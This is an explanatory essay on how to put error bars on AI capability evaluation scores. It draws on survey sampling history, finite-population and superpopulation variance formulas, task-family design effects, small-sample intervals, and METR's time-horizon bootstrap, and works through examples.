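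The evaluator could weight the short tasks by 75% and the long ones by 25%, which gives 45.3% again. Design-based statisticians do this too, and call it post-stratification. But they disagreed over whether its standard error should reflect the numbers of short and long tasks actually drawn or an average over all the numbers that the draw might have produced. According to Royall, Tim Holt and Fred Smith made clear in model-based work in 1979 that it should reflect the actual numbers.

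Royall's first major paper on the subject, in 1970, also recommended deliberately choosing the sample that predicts the total most precisely. Under the hospital model, that sample consists of the largest hospitals. Ken Brewer recalls in *The Third Controversy* that the paper was a considerable shock to the field, like reading Neyman "stood on its head". He adds that Royall had withdrawn this most extreme recommendation by 1973.

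The reason was robustness. If the true line has a constant term, so that expected discharges are α + βx, the ratio estimator is biased. For an estimate of the population average, the bias is

α(x̄ − x̄ₛ)/x̄ₛ

where x̄ is the average size in the population and x̄ₛ the average size in the sample. A sample of the largest hospitals makes x̄ₛ much bigger than x̄, which makes the bias large. The bias disappears if the two averages are equal, so Royall came to recommend balanced samples, which match the population's average size and, for protection against curved relationships, the average of its square and higher powers.

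A balanced sample looks much like the one that Gini and Galvani tried to select. Royall accepted random sampling as a way to obtain one, since it tends to produce balance and protects against unconscious bias. But he objected to what he called the Randomization Principle, the doctrine that only deliberate randomization can provide probabilities for inference. He argued that other branches of statistics had never accepted this doctrine, and that if they had, they could draw no valid inferences from observational data.

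### The reply of Hansen, Madow and Tepping

Morris Hansen led the effort to make probability sampling the standard for official surveys in the United States. Valliant, who worked for him in the 1970s, remembers that what Hansen most feared about models was that people would stop using probability sampling. In 1983 Hansen, William Madow and Benjamin Tepping published a test of how model-based intervals perform when the model is slightly wrong.

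They constructed an artificial population in which each unit has a size x and a value y, and the expected value of y is 0.4 + 0.25x. They tested the model from Royall's hospital example, in which the line passes through zero. Its only error in the expected values was to omit the constant 0.4, which is easy to miss in a scatter plot of sample points. They then drew stratified random samples that favoured large units, a common and efficient design for populations such as businesses, where a few large firms account for much of the total.

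Rao reports that for samples of 100 units, the model-based 95% intervals contained the true average only around 70% of the time. Intervals from a method that used a similar model but kept the weights from the random draw contained it 94.4% of the time.

Royall's bias formula explains the failure. Suppose the average size is 10 in the population and 15 in the sample. The true average of y is 0.4 + 0.25 × 10, or 2.90, and the bias is 0.4 × (10 − 15)/15, or −0.13. This error is less than 5% of the true average, but taking more units in the same way does not reduce it, while the standard error keeps shrinking. If a bias equals one standard error at 100 units, a 95% interval will contain the true value about 83% of the time. At 400 units, the same bias equals two standard errors, and the interval will contain the true value only 48% of the time.

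According to *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes"* (2011), Hansen, Madow and Tepping concluded only that design-based inference is preferable for descriptive results from reasonably large, well-designed surveys, because it avoids errors from a wrong model and loses little precision. They accepted that models can be important for designing samples, for small samples and for problems such as missing answers. The discussion adds that it is not always clear how large a sample is large enough.

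Model-based statisticians had two answers. One was that the example's model was poorly suited to its sampling design. Roderick Little suggested at the time that statisticians should use only models whose estimates approach the truth as the sample grows, even if the model is wrong. In this example, a model that gave each stratum its own average would have produced the standard design-based estimate. Hansen and his co-authors agreed with this in their rejoinder.

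The other concerned the criterion for judging intervals. Hansen, Madow and Tepping counted how often intervals contained the true value over repeated draws, which is the design-based criterion, whereas a model-based interval is meant to be right for the sample in hand. Rao's *Rejoinder* (2011) reports that he re-examined the example in 1997 by the model-based side's conditional standard and that the conclusion held. He also agreed with a critic, Joseph Sedransk, that it would be worth finding out whether newer ways of checking and averaging models could prevent the failure.

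The two sides were closer than the dispute suggests on the underlying danger, which is that a model can fit the sample well and still fail for the rest of the population. Royall and William Cumberland tested model-based intervals on real populations whose true values they knew, and found what Royall calls "frightening examples" of intervals that performed very badly under conditions that are hard to recognize.

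### Model-assisted estimation and calibrated Bayes

The method that achieved 94.4% coverage belongs to the model-assisted approach. Särndal, Bengt Swensson and Jan Wretman gave the standard account in their 1992 book *Model Assisted Survey Sampling*. The statistician uses a model to improve the estimate but relies on the random draw to justify it:

estimated total = Σ ŷᵢ over the whole population + Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)/πᵢ over the sample

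Here ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for unit i. The first sum adds up the predictions for every unit, and the second estimates their total error. This is the guess-based estimator from Basu's proof, except that the guesses come from a fitted model.

An evaluator could use it with a task bank. Suppose a cheaper AI model has already attempted all 400 tasks, and its results help to predict the stronger model's success rate on each. The predictions average 40%. On a simple random sample of 60 tasks, the stronger model scores five points above its predictions on average, so the estimate for the bank is 45%. If the success rates have a standard deviation of 0.446, as in the original example, a plain average of 60 tasks has a standard error of 5.8 points. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of only 0.25, the standard error falls to 3.2 points. (Both figures leave out the finite population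 correction, which would reduce them somewhat because the sample is a sizeable part of the bank.)

If the model's predictions are poor, the standard error will be larger, but in a large sample the estimate will still be close to the bank score. This protection depends on the evaluator having drawn the sample at random with known probabilities. It is weaker in small samples, where the approximations behind the standard error are less accurate.

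Little approaches the compromise from the model-based side, with calibrated Bayes. The statistician uses a Bayesian model, which combines a prior distribution with the data to give a probability for each possible value of the unknown quantity, but chooses one whose intervals would also contain the truth at about their stated rate in repeated sampling. To achieve this, Little's *Bayes, buttressed by design-based ideas, is the best overarching paradigm* (2022) recommends building the sampling design into the model, with strata as predictors and clusters as levels of a hierarchy.

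One of Little's reasons for basing inference on a model is that design-based theory alone gives poor guidance about which estimator to use. Basu mocked this weakness in 1971 with a story about a circus. The owner wants to know the total weight of 50 elephants and plans to weigh Sambo, an average one, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they give Sambo a 99/100 chance of selection and each of the others a 1/4,900 chance. The draw selects Sambo, and the Horvitz-Thompson estimate for the herd is Sambo's weight times 100/99. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the largest, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The estimator is unbiased even though every estimate it could produce here is absurdly far from the herd's true weight.

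Another reason, which matters more for dangerous capability evaluations, is that design-based intervals rely on large samples. Little notes that the standard interval for a proportion performs very poorly in small samples when the true proportion is near 0 or 1. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks once each and fails them all. The standard formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean the model can never succeed. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely gives an upper 95% bound of 13%. If the threshold were 10%, an evaluator would clear the model using the standard interval but not using the Bayesian bound.

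Little also observes that design-based theory has no method for non-random samples. Statisticians can treat such a sample as random by modelling how units came to be included, but the inclusion probabilities are then estimates from a model.

### When the data include every unit

A benchmark is usually more like a census than a survey, because the model attempts every item. A design-based statistician would therefore report no sampling error over items. To justify an error bar that reflects variation between items, evaluators need a reason to treat the complete list as a sample.

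Statisticians have disagreed about such reasons for more than a century. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) traces the idea of an infinite population to William Gosset, who wrote as "Student". In 1908 he assumed a random sample from an indefinitely large population, which he said "need not actually exist". Economists later adopted this view widely, with survey sampling the main exception.

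Deming and Frederick Stephan applied it to censuses in a 1941 paper, *On the Interpretation of Censuses as Samples*. A census completely describes a country on one day. But people who use it to make decisions or scientific generalizations are concerned with the social and economic causes of those figures, which could have produced somewhat different ones. Deming and Stephan therefore considered a census to be a sample for such uses, though not for uses that concern only the people counted, such as dividing seats in a legislature among the states. Deming later developed the same idea in his distinction between enumerative and analytic studies.

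Sociologists had the same problem with data on every country in a region or every strike in a decade. *Statistical Inference for Apparent Populations* (Richard Berk, Bruce Western and Robert Weiss, 1995) uses the term "apparent population" for a dataset where "the data on hand are all the data there are". Researchers routinely calculated significance tests for such data, although the tests describe what would happen in repeated samples that nobody could take, even in principle. Berk, Western and Weiss suggested using Bayesian inference instead, because its probabilities express uncertainty given the data in hand and require no repetition.

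Kenneth Bollen, Glenn Firebaugh and Donald Rubin each published a reply. Firebaugh called his *Will Bayesian Inference Help? A Skeptical View*. Skepticism is reasonable because a Bayesian analysis still needs a model of how the values arose, and it adds a prior distribution that other researchers may not share. It removes the imaginary repetitions but doesn't settle which larger process the data are supposed to inform us about. Rubin's title, *Bayes, Neyman, and Calibration*, refers to a standard that Little also uses, which is how often a method's intervals would be right in repeated use.

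Test items only partly fit the description of an apparent population, because an evaluator can write 60 more tasks, whereas nobody can produce another set of countries for the 1990s. In principle, an evaluator could therefore carry out the repetition that a superpopulation error bar describes and check whether the error bar was about right.

*Sampling-Based versus Design-Based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Alberto Abadie, Susan Athey, Guido Imbens and Jeffrey Wooldridge, 2020) considers a researcher with data on all 50 American states. The researcher can answer a descriptive question exactly, such as how average income differs between coastal and inland states, so the standard error is zero. The effect of a policy remains uncertain even with data on every state, because nobody observed how the states with the policy would have fared without it.

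The same distinction applies to a test. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how much a web search tool helps a model on exactly 60 tasks, and randomly assigns the tool to 30 of them. In this simple case, the variance of the estimated effect follows from a formula that Neyman derived in 1923:

S₁²/30 + S₀²/30 − S_D²/60

S₁ and S₀ are the standard deviations of the success rates across the 60 tasks with and without the tool, and S_D is the standard deviation of the tool's effect across tasks. The usual formula for comparing two samples from infinite populations has only the first two terms. If S₁ and S₀ are both 0.45 and S_D is 0.3, the usual standard error is 11.6 points, and the standard error for these 60 tasks is 11.0 points. Abadie and his co-authors show that the usual standard errors are in general too large for questions about a finite population that the researcher has largely observed.

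The difference is small here, and an evaluator can avoid the problem by running every task both with and without the tool. The only variation left for the 60 tasks would then be between attempts. Evaluators can't do this in trials with human participants, because someone who has learned to culture cells with a language model's help cannot start again as a novice without it.

### Random selection in a capability evaluation

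Language models usually choose each word using a random number generator, so repeated attempts at a task are close to a random sample of what the model would do on it. In the original example, the standard error of 0.9 points for the fixed-set score is therefore based on randomness that actually occurred.

The justification for the wider standard error, 5.8 points, depends on how the evaluator chose the 60 tasks. If they were drawn at random from the bank of 400, the random draw justifies an error bar for the bank score, whatever the other 340 tasks are like. In that case 5.8 would be slightly too large, because it omits the finite population correction.

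If the evaluator wrote the 60 tasks and there is no bank to draw them from, the arithmetic is the same, but it now relies on a model in which the tasks behave like independent draws from a supply of similar ones. That model can be wrong. For example, one author may have written 20 tasks around the same trick, or the team may have dropped tasks that were hard to grade. Richard Berk and David Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, treat such assumptions as claims about the world that researchers should have to defend.

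Hand-written tests are closest to the method of Gini and Galvani, who matched their districts on seven characteristics. A team may similarly cover each stage of an attack and several levels of difficulty. The test will then resemble the threat in the respects the team thought of. It may or may not resemble the threat in other respects, and Neyman thought only a much larger inquiry could settle that kind of question.

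If an evaluator draws 60 tasks at random from a bank of 400, the random draw justifies generalizing from those 60 to the whole bank. Generalizing from the bank to an attacker's tasks still requires a statistical model, even if the evaluator runs all 400, because people wrote the tasks in the bank.

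## How does the choice of population change the error bars?

Random variation between attempts widens a score's error bar whichever population the score describes, but the selection of tasks widens it only if the evaluator wants to make a claim about tasks outside the test.

### The variance of an average score

Suppose a model makes K pass-or-fail attempts at each of n tasks. If its true success rate on task i is pᵢ, a single attempt has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time, and zero for one it always solves or always fails. Averaging K independent attempts divides the variance by K.

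The score is the average over all n tasks. If the tasks are fixed, its variance is the sum of the n separate variances, divided by n²:

(1/n²) Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K = W/(nK)

W is the average within-item variance, meaning the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the tasks.

If each repetition instead uses n new tasks, drawn independently from an unlimited supply, the average of their true success rates also varies. Its variance is B/n, where B is the between-item variance, or how much true success rates differ across the supply. The two sources add up:

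B/n + W/(nK)

K appears only in the second term, so extra attempts do nothing to reduce the first.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends this second reading for language model evaluations in general. Miller asks analysts to suppose that the questions came from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, because analysts usually want to learn about a skill rather than a list of questions.

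An evaluator can use Miller's formula without knowing B or W, because the observed variance of the task averages estimates B + W/K. Dividing that variance by n gives the whole expression. The fixed-set formula requires an estimate of W alone, which takes at least two attempts per task. The evaluator calculates p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ) from the observed success rate on each task, multiplies it by K/(K − 1), and averages the results. The multiplication is needed because a model looks too consistent when it makes only a few attempts. For example, a model with a true success rate of 50% on a task will get the same outcome on two attempts half the time.

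For tasks with only two outcomes, B and W always add up to p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average success rate. Two tests with the same score therefore have the same total, but the split between B and W can be very different. NIST gives an example from BIG-Bench Hard, a public benchmark, where a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of questions. On word problems about simple tables, the models were consistent on each question but did much better on some questions than on others. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, they were less consistent on each question, but their success rates varied less from question to question. With equal numbers of questions and attempts, the set about tables would have the narrower error bar for the fixed questions and the wider one for new questions.

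### The finite population correction

An item bank needs a formula between these two. Suppose a bank contains only four tasks. The model always solves A and B and always fails C and D, so the bank score is 0.5. An evaluator who draws two tasks at random can get six different pairs:

| Tasks drawn | True success rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1, 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| A, D | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
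| B, C | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| B, D | 1, 0 | 0.5 |
| C, D | 0, 0 | 0 |

Two of the six averages differ from the bank score by 0.5 and the other four match it, so the variance is (0.25 + 0.25)/6, or about 0.083.

If the evaluator put the first task back before drawing the second, the same task could come up twice. Of the 16 equally likely ordered pairs, four would average 1, eight would average 0.5 and four would average 0. The eight pairs that average 1 or 0 would each have a squared deviation of 0.25 from the mean, so the variance would be 8 × 0.25/16, or 0.125. Drawing without replacement gives a smaller variance because drawing an easy task first leaves fewer easy ones, so the second draw tends to balance the first.

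The general formula for the variance of the average true success rate, when an evaluator draws n tasks from a bank of N without replacement, is

(1 − n/N) × B/n

The factor 1 − n/N is the finite population correction. For a finite bank, statisticians calculate B by dividing the sum of squared deviations by N − 1 rather than N. Here the sum is 4 × 0.25, or 1, so B is 1/3, and the formula gives 0.5 × (1/3)/2 = 0.083 again. (The figure of 0.125 uses N as the divisor, so the two differ by a third rather than a half. In a bank of 100 tasks the choice of divisor hardly matters.)

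Adding the variance from the attempts gives the full formula for a bank:

(1 − n/N) × B/n + W/(nK)

If the evaluator runs every task, n equals N and the first term disappears, leaving the fixed-set formula. As the bank grows, the correction approaches 1 and the formula approaches the one for a superpopulation.

### One score and four intervals

In a variant of the made-up evaluation, the model makes five attempts at each of the 60 tasks instead of ten. It succeeds on 126 of 300 attempts, so its score is again 0.42. The variance of the 60 task averages is 0.1927, and the estimate of W is 0.0636. B is therefore 0.1927 − 0.0636/5, or 0.18. As a check, B and W add up to 0.2436, which is 0.42 × 0.58.

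For the fixed set, the variance is 0.0636/300, or 0.000212. Its square root, the standard error, is 0.0146. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.029, so the 95% interval runs from 0.391 to 0.449. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| What the score describes | Variance | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 60 tasks | 0.0636/300 = 0.000212 | 0.0146 | 0.391 to 0.449 |
| A bank of 100, from which the evaluator drew the 60 at random | 0.4 × 0.18/60 + 0.000212 = 0.001412 | 0.0376 | 0.346 to 0.494 |
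| A bank of 400, sampled in the same way | 0.85 × 0.18/60 + 0.000212 = 0.002762 | 0.0526 | 0.317 to 0.523 |
| A superpopulation of similar tasks | 0.18/60 + 0.000212 = 0.003212 | 0.0567 | 0.309 to 0.531 |

The last interval is almost four times as wide as the first. The interval for a bank of 400 is already nearly as wide as the one for an infinite supply.

An evaluator can also account for the bank and the superpopulation in two stages. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) splits the total error into the error from observing only part of a finite pool and the error from treating the pool itself as a sample. Drawing 60 tasks from a bank of 100 adds 0.4 × 0.18/60, or 0.0012, to the variance. Treating the bank as a sample adds B/N, which is 0.18/100, or 0.0018. The sum is 0.003, the same as B/n in the last row. If the evaluator ran all 100 tasks five times each, only the second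 error would remain. The interval for the bank would shrink to plus or minus 2.2 points, but the interval for similar tasks would still be plus or minus 8.6.

Wu and colleagues also propose choosing the next item to test using a machine learning model's predictions, which are updated as results arrive. Their estimator corrects for the items' unequal chances of selection, as model-assisted estimators in survey statistics do, and remains unbiased for the pool. In their experiments on eight datasets, simpler methods such as uniform sampling sometimes did better.

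### Counting all the attempts together

One shortcut is to treat the 300 attempts as independent results and use the formula for a proportion, which gives a variance of 0.42 × 0.58/300, or 0.000812, and an interval from 0.364 to 0.476.

That interval would be right for 300 different tasks drawn from the supply, with one attempt at each. With 60 tasks and five attempts at each, it is twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set, because the calculation treats lasting differences between tasks as chance variation. It is half as wide as it should be for new tasks, because a second attempt at the same task gives much less information about other tasks than an attempt at a new one would.

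The size of the second mistake depends on the intraclass correlation, ρ = B/(B + W), which measures how similar outcomes are within a task. Pooling understates the superpopulation variance by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect, 1 + (K − 1)ρ. Here ρ is 0.74 and the design effect is 3.96, so the 300 attempts give about as much information as 76 attempts at 76 different tasks.

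The made-up numbers are realistic. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 language models five times each on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a website that checks solutions automatically. They repeated this with a second prompt, for 15,840 runs in all. Across the 14 models with consistent settings, the median intraclass correlation was also 0.74. At the median, the pooled interval was 1.96 times too wide for the fixed problems and 2.05 times too narrow for new ones. The table gives the full widths, in percentage points, of the 95% intervals for three of the models.

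| Model | Score | These 99 problems | Pooled | New problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 4.1 | 8.6 | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 4.4 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 1.9 | 8.4 | 18.6 |

Qwen-Turbo has the narrowest interval for the fixed problems because it was the most consistent, with a W of only 0.011. On average, the 16 models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

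For the last column, Zhou and colleagues used a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the evaluation by resampling its data. They drew 99 problems at random from the 99, with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. They then drew five recorded runs for each selected problem, also with replacement, and calculated the score. They repeated this 2,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

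They checked the methods on simulated data resembling three of their models. The bootstrap interval contained the average for the whole population of problems in about 95% of the simulated datasets, as it should. The pooled interval contained it in 60% to 72%, and the fixed-set interval in 12% to 48%. The fixed-set interval is meant to estimate the average for the 99 problems, and it contained that average in 91% to 95% of the datasets.

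Zhou and colleagues call it an idealization to treat their benchmark as a sample from a superpopulation, because they took the most recent problems instead of sampling from a defined population. Their figures also come from a single temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. A higher temperature would probably increase the within-item variance.

### Tasks that come in families

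The interval from 0.309 to 0.531 depends on the 60 tasks being independent draws. Evaluation teams often write several tasks around one vulnerable program or one laboratory procedure, and a model that can do one of those tasks can probably do the others.

Suppose the 60 tasks form 12 families of five, and the task averages within a family have a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2. Multiplying the superpopulation variance of 0.003212 by 2.2 gives 0.007066, which raises the standard error to 0.084 and widens the interval to between 0.255 and 0.585. For estimating performance on new families, the 60 tasks provide as much information as 27 unrelated ones.

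Even this interval is a little too narrow, because the multiplier of 1.96 requires a good estimate of the variance and 12 families are too few to provide one. A standard correction for small samples raises the multiplier to 2.20, which widens the interval to 0.235–0.605.

The evaluator must again decide what to hold fixed, in this case the task families. If the claim is about new tasks in the same 12 families, differences between the families don't add error. The variance is then 0.7 × 0.003212, or 0.00225, and the interval is 0.327 to 0.513. This interval is appropriate if the families cover every important stage of an attack, but the wider interval is appropriate if they are just 12 ideas the team happened to have.

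Families of related questions can affect the error bars even more on public benchmarks. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models with and without an adjustment for these families. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the adjustment roughly tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It multiplied the error by 1.88 on MGSM, which contains the same school mathematics questions in several languages, but by only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test.

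Miller's formula needs no assumed correlation. It adds the products of deviations for every pair of questions in the same group to the ordinary variance:

SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄), over all ordered pairs of different questions i and j in the same group

Here sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the overall average. If scores within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

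### More attempts or more tasks

An evaluator with money left over can spend it on more attempts or more tasks. For the fixed set, only more attempts improve precision. Going from five attempts per task to ten would narrow the interval from plus or minus 2.9 points to plus or minus 2.0. For new tasks, the same extra attempts would narrow it only from plus or minus 11.1 points to 10.9, while sixty more tasks with five attempts at each would narrow it to 7.9.

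Zhou and colleagues call the limit on how much repetition can reduce the variance a variance ceiling. Going from one attempt per task to infinitely many divides the superpopulation variance by 1 + W/B. This factor is 1.35 in the made-up example, so repetition can narrow the interval by at most 14%. Zhou and colleagues found a median factor of 1.34 across the 14 models, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71. Miller considers a hypothetical test on which success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes W twice B. Repetition can then remove up to two thirds of the variance, and four attempts per task remove half.

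New tasks usually cost much more than new attempts, especially if specialists have to write and check them. If cₜ is the cost of a task and cₐ the cost of an attempt, the total budget is n(cₜ + Kcₐ). Minimizing the superpopulation variance for a given budget leads to the best number of attempts per task:

K* = √(Wcₜ / (Bcₐ))

If the W/B ratio is 0.353 and a task costs 100 times as much as an attempt, an evaluator should make about six attempts at each task. The exact number matters little, since Zhou and colleagues calculated that making five attempts per task when 16 would be best widens the interval by only 1.3%.

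They conclude that, on their benchmark, the main reason to repeat attempts is to estimate B and W separately. With one attempt per task, an evaluator can estimate only their sum. Two or three attempts per task are enough for a rough estimate of each, which the evaluator needs to calculate the interval for the fixed set.

Miller advises evaluators against lowering the temperature to make the model more consistent, unless they want to study the model at the lower setting. For example, suppose a model's chances of answering a set of true-or-false questions correctly range evenly from 0 to 1. At a temperature of zero, it always gives its preferred answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. W falls to zero, but B triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts at each question cannot reduce B. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score, which would then describe a setting that users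 may not choose.

### When two models attempt the same tasks

Dangerous capability evaluations often compare a new model with its predecessor. If both attempt the same tasks, the effect of unusually easy ones mostly cancels out. Miller's formula for the variance of the difference is

(V₁ + V₂ − 2C)/n

V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two models' task averages, and C is the covariance between them.

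Suppose a second model scores 49% on the 60 tasks, seven points more than the first, with about the same variances. If the two models' task averages have a correlation of 0.6, the 95% interval for the difference on new tasks is plus or minus 9.9 points. If they were uncorrelated, it would be plus or minus 15.7 points. For the 60 tasks alone, the interval is plus or minus 4.0 points. The second model is therefore better on these tasks, but the evaluator has not established that it would be better on similar tasks.

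NIST staff found this pattern in their tests of 22 models. Zhou and colleagues found it too when they ranked their 16 models by score and compared each with the next. For 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs, they could not tell at the 95% level which model would do better on new problems.

### Statistical models of the questions

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the technical publication behind NIST's summary, compares plain averages with generalized linear mixed models. These models typically give each AI system an ability and each question a difficulty, and use an S-shaped curve to convert the difference into a probability of success. They treat the difficulties as random draws from a distribution, usually a bell curve.

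NIST's summary reports that on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, all the methods gave much the same scores when used to estimate performance on similar questions. The simple average produced valid intervals, running more attempts per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. For performance on the fixed questions alone, the simple average's standard error was much too large because it included variation between questions, the B/n term that the fixed-set formula omits.

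The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, as it does in the model-based approach to surveys. If the difficulties do not follow the assumed distribution, the narrower interval may be wrong. NIST points out that fitting such a model also helps evaluators check these assumptions and find problems in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, for example, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models.

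*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, November 2026) instead focuses on the tasks in the test. It starts from an extreme case in which a model always solves half of the problems and always fails the rest. Repeating the test then gives the same results every time, so the true sampling error is zero, but an interval designed for new problems would still be wide.

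Kuancheng Ye's method starts with every possible distribution of success rates over the problems. For each one, it calculates how many problems the model should solve at least once, at least twice and so on, and how much those counts would vary if the evaluation were repeated on the same problems. It discards the distributions that fit the observed counts too poorly. The interval for whatever quantity the evaluator wants is the range of that quantity's values across the remaining distributions.

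Ye's method guarantees at least the stated coverage for any number of problems and attempts. An ordinary bootstrap that treated the observed success rates as the true ones fell short of the stated coverage in 41 of 135 simulated settings. The guarantee can make the intervals wide. On data from real models, with up to 128 attempts per problem, Ye's intervals were wider than those from AMARI, an existing method that is only approximately valid. When Ye extended the intervals to cover new problems, they were about twice as wide as AMARI's.

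His method also applies to quantities other than the average, such as the share of problems a model can ever solve. The data provide a lower bound on that share but almost no upper bound, because the model may still have a small chance of solving a problem it has never solved. If a model fails all five attempts at a task, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 45%.

### Small tests and extreme scores

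All the intervals above add and subtract a multiple of the standard error. This works because of the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. However, dangerous capability evaluations may have only a few dozen tasks, and a model may fail or solve nearly all of them.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions for models with known success rates, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The ordinary bootstrap was also unreliable on small tests, and both intervals have zero width if a model fails every question.

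Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 20 tasks and solves one. The standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or 0.049, and the standard 95% interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%. A success rate can't be negative, and the upper end is too low because the standard error is based on the observed rate of 5%. If the true rate were 15%, results would vary much more than this standard error implies, and a single success in 20 would be unsurprising.

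Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova recommend two alternatives for independent tasks with one attempt each. The Wilson interval contains every success rate that would be compatible with the observed score, using the standard error that this rate would imply. With z = 1.96 and an observed rate p̂, its ends are

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For one success in 20, this gives 0.9% to 23.6%. The other alternative is Bayesian. If the evaluator treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand, then after S successes in n tasks the success rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + n − S. For one success in 20, the middle 95% runs from 1.2% to 23.8%. The two intervals nearly agree, and both extend about nine percentage points higher than the standard interval.

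When there are several attempts per task, an evaluator should not use the total number of attempts as n, because that would pool them again. One option is to use the equivalent number of independent attempts. In the 60-task example, this number is 76, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.315 to 0.532, very close to the original 0.309 to 0.531. The standard method works reasonably well there because the score is near the middle of the range and there are 60 separate tasks.

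Bowyer and colleagues found that even the adjusted standard errors Miller recommends for related questions gave poor coverage on small tests. They prefer a Bayesian model in which each group of questions has its own success rate, and those rates vary around an overall one. The same model suits repeated attempts at tasks, with the attempts at each task forming a group.

### How METR resamples its tasks

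METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports a quantity more complicated than an average score. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, at which a model is likely to succeed half the time. METR (2026) described the method in March. For each model, it fits a curve that relates the probability of success to the length of the task:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

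Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

At that time the suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 tasks each, and a model typically made eight attempts at each task. METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap that has one more level than the one for the LeetCode problems. It resamples families, then tasks within each selected family, then attempts at each selected task. It refits the curve to every resampled dataset, and the spread of the resulting horizons gives the interval.

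METR resamples task families, so its interval describes a superpopulation of task families. To get an interval for the fixed suite, METR would keep the families and tasks as they are and resample only the attempts.

The task weights also help define the population. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single-task family. The larger family would count 16 times as much if all tasks had equal weight, and the two would count equally if all families did.

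METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a wide interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The previous suite, with 170 tasks instead of 228, gave an even wider interval, from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The new suite has 31 tasks that would take a human at least eight hours, up from 14, and those tasks provide most of the information about a model this capable. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its results, often a factor of two in each direction.

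In the same update, METR examined whether moving its tests to new software had affected scores, a question these intervals do not answer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old software (interval 49 to 171) and 78 minutes with the new (39 to 150), and the intervals overlapped almost completely. But both runs used the same tasks, so variation between tasks was irrelevant to the comparison, and METR noted that its bootstrap overstates the variance between runs. When METR compared the scores task by task, it found that o3 and GPT-4o had done significantly better with the old software.

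A bootstrap also leaves out any source of error it does not resample. METR's intervals treat the human completion times as exact, although most of those for its longest tasks are estimated, not measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%. The choice of curve is another source of error, and METR found that reasonable alternatives would lower the horizons of recent models by up to 35%, which generally still leaves them inside the published intervals.

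Resampling a suite can repeat or omit its tasks, but it cannot add a kind of task that the suite lacks. None of METR's tasks in March would have taken a human more than 30 hours, and by May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), was published on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the resulting designs useful. The earlier suite consisted mainly of software tasks that a program could grade, so resampling it could not have shown how models would do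 on that task.

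## Can a test set that nobody sampled speak for threat-relevant tasks?

In the made-up evaluation, the widest interval around the score of 42% runs from 31% to 53%. It allows for luck in which 60 tasks the team wrote, on the assumption that this luck could have either raised or lowered the score. But if everyone who writes such tests tends to choose tasks that suit a model better than an attacker's tasks would, most new sets of 60 would also give a score that is too high, and the interval would be centred too high.

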